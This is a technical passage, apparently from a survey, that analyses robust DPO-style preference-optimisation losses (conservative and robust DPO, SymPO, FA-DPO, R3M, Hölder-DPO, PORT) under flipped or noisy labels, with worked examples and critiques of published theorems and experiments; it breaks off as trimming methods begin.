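
The noisy-label likelihood fails this test. With z = 2.20 and e = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.11. The noisy-label loss is 0.20 if the label is unchanged and 1.71 if it flips, for a weighted average of 0.35. Chowdhury and colleagues count this bias as a drawback, which the noisy-label likelihood shares with conservative DPO.

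But a biased loss need not produce a biased answer. If p is the true probability of preferring A, the expected noisy-label loss is smallest when the predicted probability of the record matches the actual one:

e + (1 − 2e)σ(d) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

For e below one half, this happens only when σ(d) = p. The noisy-label likelihood is therefore Fisher consistent as long as e is correct. The bias changes the value of the loss but not the location of its minimum. Conservative DPO moves the minimum, so it won't recover the true gaps however much data it has.

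An unbiased loss can give an infinite estimate on a finite sample. Suppose that 95 of 100 recorded votes favour A and the flip rate e is 0.1. Even if every annotator preferred A, we would expect only 90 votes for A. With 95, both corrected methods estimate an infinite gap. The noisy-label loss levels off as the gap grows, whereas the robust DPO loss falls without limit. Any count above 90 also gives an infinite estimate, and if the true share is 99%, this happens in about a third of 100-vote samples.

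When each comparison has only one label, the recorded share is always 100%, so the robust DPO loss for each comparison has no lower bound. A comparison's gap can stay finite only if it shares features with other comparisons or training stops early.

### What robust DPO costs

Subtracting cz from the loss raises the gradient weight of every comparison by e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. Wrong labels get this increase too, so at a 40% flip rate a wrong label has a weight between 2 and 3, compared with at most 1 in plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the larger weights lead to faster progress in the right direction overall.

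That answer is sound for random flips, but it shows that robust DPO corrects an average and does not resist outliers. In the 90–10 pair, a vote for B has an influence of −10 under plain maximum likelihood. Under robust DPO, its influence is −11.4 at a flip rate of 10% and −32 at 40%. An attacker's vote gains as much influence as one flipped by accident, but the attacker's votes don't cancel out.

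The individual losses also become very noisy. For a comparison with z = 2.20 and a flip rate of 40%, the robust loss is −4.3 if the label is right and 6.7 if it was flipped. The average equals the loss without flips, 0.11, as expected from the proof, but the standard deviation is 5.4, about fifty times as large.

Chowdhury and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the error of the fitted coefficients. For a model whose reward is linear in d features, trained on n comparisons, the error is at most of order

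√(d/n) / (1 − 2e).

Robust DPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels to achieve the same accuracy. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate e of 10%, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

The theorem assumes a known flip rate and bounded features and coefficients. Its bound covers error only along directions in which the compared outputs differ. The bound also contains an unstated constant, equal to one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve across the gaps the model can express. If gaps can reach 4.6, that slope is about 0.01, so the constant is about 100. For neural networks, the bound includes another term that doesn't shrink with more data.

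The factor of 25 is only a rough guide. For a pair with 100 clean votes and a true share of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With 40% flips, the recorded share is 58% on average and the standard error of the corrected share is 25 points. Getting back to 3 points takes about 6,800 votes, or 68 times as many. For a pair whose true share is close to 50%, the factor is 25. The noisy-label likelihood gives the same estimate as robust DPO in samples this large, so it needs just as many votes, because changing the loss function can't recover the information lost to random flips.

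The same construction works for other losses, such as those of two DPO relatives, SLiC and IPO. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), and IPO uses a squared loss, (z − ½)². The corrected hinge loss also has no lower bound. The corrected squared loss does have one, because its squared term eventually outgrows its linear term. Its minimum for a single label moves from z = 0.5 to z = 1/(2(1 − 2e)), which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 40%.

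### How the corrections perform in tests

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model by current standards, continued each review from its first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sentiment classifier's score for positive sentiment served as the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of these pairs for training, and flipped each preference label with probability 0.4.

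After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO trained on the noisy labels dipped to 0.72 before ending at 0.88, and conservative DPO ended at 0.83. SLiC and IPO, without corrections, scored 0.90 and 0.82. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the robust loss again scored highest, at 0.94. This time the conservative loss scored higher than the plain one, 0.87 to 0.78.

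This test favours robust DPO because the flips were uniform, as the method assumes, and positive sentiment is easy to learn. By the rule of thumb above, 10,000 pairs at 40% flips carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough. The published standard deviations measure how much the reward varied between generated reviews, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

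The dialogue test used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where nobody knows the true flip rate. The researchers tried rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with robust DPO, and 10% worked best. They used the same rate for conservative DPO, which gave robust DPO an advantage. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, with other language models as judges. For GPT-2-large, the improvement was 24.3% with robust DPO, 22.2% with plain DPO and 18.3% with conservative DPO. For Llama-2-7B, a larger model, the figures were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%.

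Conservative DPO did better in a more recent comparison. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, and scored the trained models with a separate preference model. Llama-2-7B scored 2.66 with plain DPO, 3.18 with conservative DPO and 3.30 with robust DPO. The gap between the two corrections is smaller than the variation between runs. With Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the scores were 2.18, 2.38 and 2.60, in the same order.

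Both corrections did worse than the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, which gives each token its own weight and scored 3.82 and 2.98. They also did worse than several methods that filter or reweight whole comparisons. A proposed method is expected to do well in its developers' own tests, but the filtering and reweighting methods came from other groups. Their better results suggest that correcting the average leaves room for improvement even when the flips are uniform.

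### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Outside simulations, the analyst has to guess e. The next table shows the effect of a wrong guess for the earlier pair, which has a true gap of 2.20, a true flip rate of 10% and a recorded share of 82%.

| Assumed flip rate | Gap from robust DPO or noisy-label likelihood | Gap from conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.78 | 1.31 |
| 10% (correct) | 2.20 | 1.13 |
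| 15% | 3.11 | 0.96 |
| 20% | infinite | 0.81 |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, but assuming too high a rate is worse because the correction removes honest dissent as if it came from flips. With an assumed rate of 15%, every pair on which more than about 94% of annotators truly agree gets an infinite gap. Conservative DPO can't fail this way, although it is wrong at every assumed rate above zero.

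For any guessed flip rate e below one half, the correction doesn't change which of two directly compared responses scores higher. This makes e hard to tune. Chowdhury and colleagues chose e for the dialogue data by accuracy on held-out comparisons, which depends only on which response scores higher. That accuracy changes with e only where a changed score gap reorders another pair through shared features, or where it changes the course of training.

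Published noise rates are poor estimates of the flip rate, because they may include honest disagreement as well as random flips. A developer who used the published rate for Anthropic's data, over 25%, as the flip rate would probably overcorrect.

The flip rate e is known exactly in randomised response, a survey technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions, because the procedure sets it. Before submitting a preference between A and B, the annotator tosses a coin. On heads they submit their true preference, and on tails they toss again and submit A on heads or B on tails. The submitted label is then wrong 25% of the time (e = 0.25), so nobody who sees it can be sure what the annotator thinks. A label for A multiplies the odds that the annotator prefers A by only (1 − e)/e = 3.

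Here robust DPO and the noisy-label likelihood can use e = 0.25 without having to estimate it, but they need four times as many samples as they would without the flips. Stronger privacy raises this multiple quickly. Limiting the change in the odds to a factor of 1.5 requires a flip rate of 40%, which means 25 times as many samples. The correction removes only the effect of the coin toss, so if 5% of annotators misclick beforehand, that 5% error remains in the labels.

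### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses are immune to uniform flips without any correction. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is an example, because σ(−z) and σ(z) always add up to 1. The expected loss under random flips is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that L(z) + L(−z) is constant, random flips at rate e multiply the expected loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant. The multiplier is positive when e is below one half, so the minimum stays in the same place and the analyst doesn't need to know e exactly. This doesn't hold for the logistic loss, which isn't symmetric because L(z) + L(−z) grows as z moves away from zero.

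Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extended this idea from classification to preferences. Their method, SymPO, replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric loss.

The drawback is that a symmetric loss discards the size of the reward gap. If a share q of the votes favours A, the average loss of a fitted gap d is

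qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d) = (2q − 1)ℓ(d) + a constant.

When q is above one half, the best d is whatever minimizes ℓ(d), regardless of q. For the sigmoid loss, that is infinity. A 55–45 pair and a 99–1 pair therefore get the same d, so the loss recovers which output is better but not by how much. This limitation follows from the loss's immunity to uniform flips. When e is 10%, flips turn a 90% share into 82%, so a method that works without knowing e must treat those two shares the same.

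Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward ranks all outputs correctly, the policy trained on it earns a higher true reward than the reference model, even if the gaps between fitted rewards are wrong. The proof assumes that some outputs are truly better than others and that the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability. The improvement may be small, and the sizes of the fitted gaps still determine how far training moves the model.

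They also consider errors that are more common in one direction, as when an annotator favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They prove Liang and colleagues' point that a single error rate is enough when the outputs appear in random order, and show that this rate is the weighted average of the two directions' rates. For instance, if the first output is better in 80% of comparisons, and errors occur in half of the other 20% but nowhere else, the average rate is 10%.

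Averaging doesn't remove the annotator's bias, though, because the errors still fall on one kind of comparison. Suppose 40% of labels flip when the GPT-3 answer is better and none flip otherwise. Under a symmetric loss, comparisons where the GPT-3 answer is better then count 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 times as much as the rest. A reward model flexible enough to fit both kinds still ranks the answers correctly, but one that can't fit both will favour GPT-4's answers.

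If only the order matters, plain DPO may not need a correction either. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO, IPO and SLiC trained without correction on data with flipped labels. In their model, each prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the network's internal representations of prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, one for prompts where the first answer is right and one for prompts where the second is. They also considered training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice.

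If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero up to a flip rate of

½ − a term of order √(log N / N),

where N is the number of training examples. Solving this for N gives a requirement that grows like 1/(1 − 2e)², apart from the logarithm. Uncorrected training thus pays about the same price in data for the right order as robust DPO pays for the right gaps.

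The result depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. The bound on the error is proportional to exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the dimension of the representation and γ measures tightness. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential is about 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and less than one in a million at γ = 0.2. Im and Li checked that representations from Llama-3.1-8B have nearly equal length and point in similar directions within each cluster, as their analysis assumes. But they checked this on short statements about an AI system's personality, which are much simpler than comparisons between long answers.

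### A separate flip rate for every comparison

All the corrections so far use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which uses the noisy-label likelihood with a separate rate for each comparison:

−log(e_i + (1 − 2e_i)s_i).

The logistic model from the previous section predicts e_i. If it predicts 50%, the loss is log 2 whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has no effect on them. If it predicts more than 50%, the loss falls as the gap becomes more negative, so the language model learns the opposite of the recorded label. Conservative and robust DPO apply the same correction to every label, so they can't ignore or reverse individual labels.

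After a warm-up phase that concentrates on the flip model, training alternates between the flip model, for some batches, and the language model. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the same rewards as training on clean data if the flip model is correct. They also prove that the flip model converges to the truth if the preference model is already correct. Neither theorem covers the start of training, when both models are wrong. Since different combinations of rewards and flip rates can produce the same labels, it isn't obvious that alternating between fitting one and fitting the other leads to the right combination.

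The experiments use artificial flips that depend on the content of the comparison. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test comparisons correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
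| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helps at 20%, but at 40% it does worse than plain DPO and slightly worse than guessing. Here both the noise model and the assumed flip rate are wrong. When flips depend on the content, the wrong labels form a consistent pattern, and robust DPO reinforces it by giving extra weight to all labels.

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly changes as the flips double, which reflects how the experimenters made them. They gave each comparison a flip probability based on its features and then flipped every label whose probability exceeded 80%. Anyone who learns this rule can reverse the affected labels, so the flips destroy little information. Uniform flips at 40% would have multiplied the data needed by 25. Although the experimenters let FA-DPO see only the lengths of the answers, length was evidently enough to predict most of the flips, and human errors are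 unlikely to be so regular.

In the rows without added flips, which are closer to real use, FA-DPO ranked test comparisons more accurately than the other methods, but its generated answers were no better. A judge model preferred FA-DPO's answers to the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO's answers.

The warm-up also improves accuracy. On a second dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. If the flip model starts from poor estimates, the language model learns from labels that the method has wrongly reversed or ignored, and its rewards then feed into the next round of flip estimates.

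## Limiting the influence of any single label

Robust DPO corrects the average effect of random flips, but it gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones. Methods in the tradition of Huber and Tukey limit the influence of labels that contradict the fitted rewards. In plain DPO, a label's gradient weight, which sets how strongly it changes the fitted rewards, rises towards 1 as the contradiction grows. R3M caps this weight at a lower value, and Hölder-DPO makes it fall back to zero.

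### A shift for each comparison

R3M is the method that Bukharin and colleagues built on their sparse-shift model, in which a few comparisons have their reward gap moved by an unknown amount δ. It fits the shifts together with the rewards. For a comparison with reward gap z, the loss is

−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

Without the second term, a large enough shift could explain any label, and the labels would provide no information about the rewards. The second term is a penalty of λ per unit of shift, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians use a penalty on absolute values, called an L1 penalty, when they expect few exceptions, because it sets many of the fitted values to exactly zero.

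For a given z, the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

With λ = 0.6, the shift is zero whenever z is above −0.41. At z = −2 it is 1.59, which brings z + δ up to −0.41, where the recorded label has a probability of 40%. Training alternates between computing the shifts for the current rewards and updating the rewards with those shifts. Each shift takes one line of arithmetic, so R3M needs hardly more computation than ordinary training.

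Substituting the best shift back into the loss removes δ altogether. Bukharin and colleagues present the shifts as a model of outliers and don't spell out this consequence, but it explains what the method does. Above the threshold the loss is the ordinary logistic loss. Below it, the loss is a straight line:

−log(1 − λ) + λ(log(1/λ − 1) − z).

The line has slope −λ, so the gradient weight of every comparison is the smaller of σ(−z) and λ.

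Huber's best-known estimator limits the influence of measurements in the same way. Each measurement contributes its signed distance from the estimate, capped at a cutoff in either direction, and the estimate is the value at which the contributions sum to zero. For the measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 600 with a cutoff of 2, the contributions at 4 are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the estimate is 4, the same as if the last measurement were 6.

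When estimating a mean, a measurement can lie any distance from it, so capping each measurement's influence can make a large difference. The gradient weight in DPO never exceeds 1 even without a cap, so a cap of 0.6 removes at most 40% of it.

### The bias that the cap introduces

The cap breaks Fisher consistency because it acts mainly on dissenting votes. In the 90–10 pair with λ = 0.6, let s be the fitted probability of preferring A. Each vote for A pushes the gap up by 1 − s, and each vote for B pushes it down by the capped amount, 0.6. These balance when 90(1 − s) = 10 × 0.6, which gives s = 0.933 and a gap of 2.64, compared with 2.20 without the cap.

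The cap enlarges gaps and random flips shrink them, so the two errors partly cancel. The table uses λ = 0.6.

| True share preferring A | True gap | R3M, no flips | Maximum likelihood, 10% flips | R3M, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.64 | 1.52 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.10 | 2.11 | 2.55 |

No single value of λ makes them cancel for every pair. When 10% of labels flip, setting λ to 0.456 restores the 90% pair's true gap exactly, but it gives the 60% pair a gap of 0.71 instead of the true 0.41.

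The cap also does little against a single bad vote. One more vote for B in the 90–10 pair lowers the fitted gap by about 0.10 under either method. R3M does only slightly better when the bad label has high leverage. In the one-feature example, a single bad label on a pair that differs by 20 units lowers the maximum likelihood coefficient from 2.20 to 0.85 and the R3M coefficient from 2.64 to 1.39.

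Both coefficients turn negative when the difference exceeds 80 units. The cap no longer has any effect there, because a comparison with a gap near zero has a gradient weight of about 0.5, below the limit of 0.6.

### R3M in tests

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, with labels from simulated teachers. Their "irrational" teacher reverses the clearest comparisons, where capping the influence of labels that contradict confident predictions should help most. On the running robot, with 6.25%, 12.5% and 25% of labels reversed, R3M earned 90%, 87% and 21% of the reward obtained with the true reward function, compared with 94%, 84% and 9% for the standard loss. On a four-legged robot, R3M earned 92%, 82% and 26%, compared with 88%, 75% and 21% for the standard loss. The cap helped in most of these cases, but reward still fell sharply when 25% of labels were reversed.

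Some of the largest gains came with the stochastic teacher, at a setting where its labels were fairly random. The four-legged robot went from 67% to 85%, and a hopping robot from 41% to 65%. These gains are odd because the stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model (with all rewards divided by a constant), so its labels contain no contamination for R3M to resist. R3M may have helped by enlarging the gaps, or by changing how a small network trains. Results also varied widely across the ten runs. The researchers selected settings by the return of the trained robot, which a developer without the true reward cannot do.

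The language-model experiments combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2-7B on two public datasets, without artificially flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each trained model's answers to 800 test prompts against the starting model's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, R3M won 64.13% of the time and plain DPO won 59.88%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were 62.13% and 57.71%.

The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 2.4 percentage points if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent, so each gain is a little under two standard errors. The judge could also declare a tie, and the lead is smaller when losses are subtracted from wins, at 52.6% against 48.7% for dialogue and 51.0% against 48.7% for summaries.

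R3M gave a nonzero shift to 10.8% of the summary comparisons and 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons. Claude agreed with the human label less often where the shift was nonzero, so the shifts identify doubtful labels. When the researchers randomly flipped additional labels, R3M still outperformed DPO on both tasks, by a wider margin on summaries.

### What the R3M theorem proves

Bukharin and colleagues also prove an error bound. They consider a finite set of prompts and answers in which each answer has its own reward, so there are no extreme features and no leverage. If k of the n comparisons have a shifted gap and there are m rewards to learn, the squared error of the fitted rewards is at most of order

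(k + m) / n.

With clean data, the error would be of order m/n. The paper concludes that R3M can learn the reward as accurately as if there were no outliers, provided k is no larger than m.

The bound holds for a particular penalty, λ = 1/n, in an objective that averages the losses of all comparisons but sums the penalties. Multiplying that objective by n gives each comparison its full loss and a penalty of 1 per unit of shift. The slope of the logistic loss has magnitude σ(−z), which is always below 1. Any nonzero shift therefore adds more penalty than it removes in loss, so every fitted shift is zero.

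The estimator in the theorem is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the rewards. The bound may well be correct, but it also applies to the standard method, so it shows no advantage for R3M. The version in the experiments applies λ to each comparison's loss, with λ below 1. This version does produce nonzero shifts, but the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem's claim about identifying outliers fails for the same reason, because an estimator can satisfy the bound without identifying any. The bound includes the average squared error of the fitted shifts. If all the fitted shifts are zero, this error is the average squared size of the true shifts, which is small because few comparisons have a nonzero shift.

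The proof also assumes that the size of every shift stays below a fixed limit. This excludes an annotator who reverses a label with certainty, because that would require an infinite shift. Nearly certain flips satisfy the assumption, but they make the constant in the bound very large, since it grows exponentially with the largest shift. If gaps can reach 2.20 and an adversary gives the worse answer a 99% chance of winning, the shift is −6.79 and the bound includes a factor of about 260 million.

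### Powers in place of logarithms

Maximum likelihood charges −log s for a label that the model gave probability s, and this cost grows without limit as s falls to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues replace the logarithm with a power. They use the density-power divergence, a measure of the mismatch between data and model that Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. Its loss for one observation is

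−(1 + γ) × (probability of the observed outcome)^γ + γ × (sum over all possible outcomes of probability^(1 + γ)).

The first term rewards the model for making the observation probable. If the model gives an observation probability zero, the reward is zero, so the loss stays finite. The second term discourages overconfidence. A larger γ discounts improbable observations faster, and the method approaches maximum likelihood as γ approaches zero.

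Once the two answers are given, a comparison has only two possible labels, with probabilities s and 1 − s. The loss is then

−(1 + γ)s^γ + γ[s^(1 + γ) + (1 − s)^(1 + γ)].

This loss is Fisher consistent for every γ above zero, so if 90% of honest votes favour A, the average loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 90%.

Hölder-DPO uses a shorter formula:

−(1 + γ)s^γ + γs^(1 + γ).

Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of the sum leaves out the probability of the other label. They treat the whole record as the outcome, so the exact sum would run over every possible prompt and pair of answers. They estimate it from the recorded labels alone and acknowledge that the approximation is coarse. For a given pair of answers, however, the missing term depends only on the other label's probability, 1 − s, which the model already provides.

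The omission changes what the method estimates. The results below come from substituting values of γ into the printed formula and are not claims from the paper.

| γ | Loss in Hölder-DPO | Its fit to the 90–10 pair | Full divergence | Its fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − s)² − 1 | 90% | 2(1 − s)² − 1 | 90% |
| 2 (default) | 2s³ − 3s² | approaches 100% | 3(1 − s)² − 1 | 90% |

At γ = 1, Hölder-DPO minimises (1 − s)², the squared-error score often used to grade probability forecasts, which is Fisher consistent. At γ = 2, the default, the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to −1. The loss is therefore symmetric and recovers only the order of the two answers. Between these settings, the fitted gap is the true gap divided by 2 − γ, so at γ = 1.5 it is twice the true gap. Summing over both labels would have avoided the problem, because the full divergence at γ = 2 is also the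 squared-error score, on a different scale.

For any γ, the gradient weight of the loss as printed is proportional to s^γ(1 − s)². The factor s^γ makes the weight approach zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, which is the redescending property that Fujisawa and colleagues wanted. The squared-error score also has this property, so a loss can redescend and still recover the size of the gap.

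### Hölder-DPO in tests

Fujisawa and colleagues first repeated the film-review experiment in which Chowdhury and colleagues had tested robust DPO. At each flip rate from 10% to 40%, Hölder-DPO had a higher mean reward over ten runs than plain DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO.

At 40% flips, its reward was 0.898 with γ = 1, 0.942 with γ = 2 and 0.956 with γ = 6. The γ = 1 setting did worst, even though it is the only one that recovers the size of the gap. The film-review data contained random flips but no honest disagreement, so there were no true Bradley-Terry gaps to recover, and the best strategy was to learn the order of the answers.

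A harder test used OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, with 40% of its preference labels flipped. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO also performed best on a dialogue dataset in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor answers. These tests used two smaller models and flipped up to 40% of the labels.

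All of these tests flipped labels uniformly. A symmetric loss is immune to uniform flips whether or not it redescends, so the results can't separate the effect of symmetry from that of redescending. A run with the full divergence at γ = 2, which redescends but is not symmetric, would have separated them. Flips concentrated on one kind of content would have been a harder test, because symmetry doesn't protect against them.

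### Which losses redescend

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment method has the redescending property, based on their analysis of five losses: DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO, IPO and Dr. DPO. The claim is right for the first four, because the gradient weight tends to a positive constant in the first three and grows without limit in IPO, which uses a squared loss.

Their list omits the noisy-label likelihood, which Chowdhury and colleagues had discussed a year earlier. Its gradient weight at flip rate e is

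(1 − 2e)s(1 − s) / (e + (1 − 2e)s).

As s falls to zero, the numerator goes to zero and the denominator goes to e, so the weight goes to zero for any e above zero. This happens because the model already includes some probability that a label was flipped. That probability can account for a label that would otherwise be almost impossible, so the rewards need not change to fit it.

Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more awkward case. Fujisawa and colleagues say that a flipped label's influence on it tends to the same kind of constant as in DPO. But the loss they print for it is

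−β′ log(average of s^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a tuning parameter and the average runs over the comparisons. Differentiating this gives each comparison a weight of

s^(1/β′)(1 − s) / (average of s^(1/β′)).

The first factor goes to zero as s does, and one extreme comparison barely changes the average over a large dataset, so under the printed formula Dr. DPO also redescends. This protection can weaken if training computes the average within small batches, because a batch of bad comparisons has a small average, and dividing by it restores their weight. With a batch of one, the loss reduces to plain DPO.

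Dr. DPO also loses accuracy. For β′ above 1, a single pair's fitted gap is the true gap times β′/(β′ − 1), so at β′ = 2 it is twice the true gap. At β′ = 1 the method maximises the average probability of the recorded labels, which is equivalent to minimising the symmetric sigmoid loss.

The next table compares gradient weights for labels that contradict the fit increasingly strongly. It uses an assumed flip rate of 20% for robust DPO and the noisy-label likelihood, and λ = 0.6 for R3M.

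| Method | z = 0 | z = −2 | z = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Robust DPO | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| R3M | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.375 | 0.066 | 0.00004 |

The trend along each row matters more than the row's overall level, because changing the learning rate can rescale the whole row. From z = 0 to z = −6, the weight doubles in DPO, rises by a fifth in R3M and falls by a factor of about 10,000 in Hölder-DPO at its default setting.

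### Errors on close pairs, and early mistakes

A redescending loss ignores a label only if the model confidently predicts the opposite. On a close pair, a wrong label looks just like a right one and gets the same weight. In Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, the weight is highest at z = 0, so errors on close pairs have more effect than other errors.

A redescending loss can't make up for missing information, even on a pair where one response is clearly better. If 10% of labels are flipped, the squared-error score shrinks the estimated gap between the two responses exactly as much as maximum likelihood does, because all Fisher consistent losses fit a single pair in the same way. The proofs for Hölder-DPO avoid this problem by assuming that flipped labels have almost no probability under the true model and that the fit is already near the truth.

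The property does help when other comparisons inform the model's predictions. In the one-feature example, the coefficient fitted with the squared-error score stays at 2.20 when one bad label is added on a pair that differs by 20 units. At that coefficient, the model assigns the bad label a probability near zero, so the label gets no weight in the fit.

But the outcome can depend on where training starts. Suppose the bad pair differs by 100 units instead, and the coefficient starts at zero. All gaps are zero, so every comparison has a gradient weight of 0.25. The 100 ordinary comparisons, split 90 to 10, push the coefficient up with a force of 80 × 0.25 = 20. The bad label pushes it down with a force of 100 × 0.25 = 25. The coefficient settles at −0.0035, where the model ranks B slightly above A in all the ordinary comparisons.

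A better solution exists at 2.20, where the total loss is 10 instead of 25, but training that follows the slope from zero won't find it. Starting from the maximum likelihood fit doesn't help either, because that fit is also just below zero. The result of training with a redescending loss can depend on the starting point, unlike with the logistic loss, which has only one minimum in a linear model.

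A similar trap exists for a single pair if γ is above 2. At γ = 4, if the model initially gives A less than a 25% chance, training pushes it further towards B even though 90% of votes favour A. At γ = 2, training always pushes in the right direction, but the push can be negligible. If the fitted gap is −6 for a pair that A wins 90–10, the upward push is about 30,000 times weaker than in DPO.

Pretrained language models often start with sensible preferences, but where those preferences are wrong, a redescending loss gives less weight to the labels that would correct them.

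### Weights for individual tokens

All the losses so far give each comparison a single weight. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is too coarse, because most of a bad answer may be harmless. If a response says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is the largest city, only a few tokens are wrong. Their method, PORT, sets a weight for each token position.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward gap in DPO is a sum over token positions. PORT multiplies each position's term by a weight before adding them up. To choose the weights, Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error that flips cause in the gradient and minimised it. The resulting weight is proportional to

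exp(−λ × flip probability × size of the gradient at that position),

where λ is a new tuning parameter. Positions that could do more harm, because their label is doubtful or their gradient large, count for less.

The flip probability is unobserved, and computing a gradient for every token takes a lot of compute. PORT instead uses token probabilities, which the model already produces. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in the training batch. At each position, it then subtracts the percentile rank of the preferred answer's token from that of the rejected answer's token to get a difference F, and sets the weight to 1.5 exp(−0.3F). A caption in the paper has the opposite sign, but only the minus sign fits the explanation in the text.

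The substitute only roughly approximates the quantity it replaces. Their correlation over 8,752 tokens was 0.45, so the substitute accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also pairs tokens by position, comparing the tenth token of one answer with the tenth of the other even when the answers have nothing in common by then.

The percentile difference lies between −1 and 1, so the weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02, and PORT never gives a token zero weight. It still applies the logistic loss to the weighted sum, so a label that strongly contradicts the fit keeps nearly its full gradient weight. PORT therefore neither caps a label's influence nor shrinks it toward zero as the contradiction grows. The typical weight is about 1.5, which acts like a larger β in DPO, so some of PORT's advantage over DPO may come from this scaling rather than from weighting tokens differently.

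Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for small departures from equal weights to reduce the gradient error. When every label is equally likely to be flipped, the flip rate must exceed the model's average gradient weight on clean comparisons. That gradient weight is about one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half, and reducing a comparison's weight removes more good signal than bad. With 30% flips, the condition holds once the model gives the correct label a probability above 70% on average. For labels that follow a Bradley-Terry model, the condition holds only if the labels are noisier than the model being trained predicts.

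In tests on Anthropic's harmlessness data, PORT outperformed DPO at every noise level. After training with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, a separate model judged 56%, 55% and 53% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 45%, 42% and 38% of DPO's. Dr. DPO reached 48% with 40% of labels flipped. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, where they are hardest to recognise, PORT scored 49%, Dr. DPO 44% and DPO 38%. Both reweighting methods still beat DPO, but by a smaller margin. Zhu and colleagues did not compare PORT with R3M or Hölder-DPO.

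## Removing suspect comparisons by trimming and filtering

Trimming deletes the least plausible comparisons, whereas a redescending loss keeps them in the dataset with almost no weight. In trimmed maximum likelihood, the analyst guesses the share ε of bad labels, and the method looks for the reward function and the set of (1 − ε)n comparisons that together give the smallest total of −log σ(z). The analyst doesn't have to identify the bad labels, because the search leaves out the comparisons that fit worst.

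Even with only 100 comparisons, there are 75 million ways to drop five, so analysts approximate the search by alternating between two easier steps. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) traces this heuristic to Adrien-Marie Legendre, who published the method of least squares in 1805.

### The alternating algorithm

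For preferences the algorithm works as follows:

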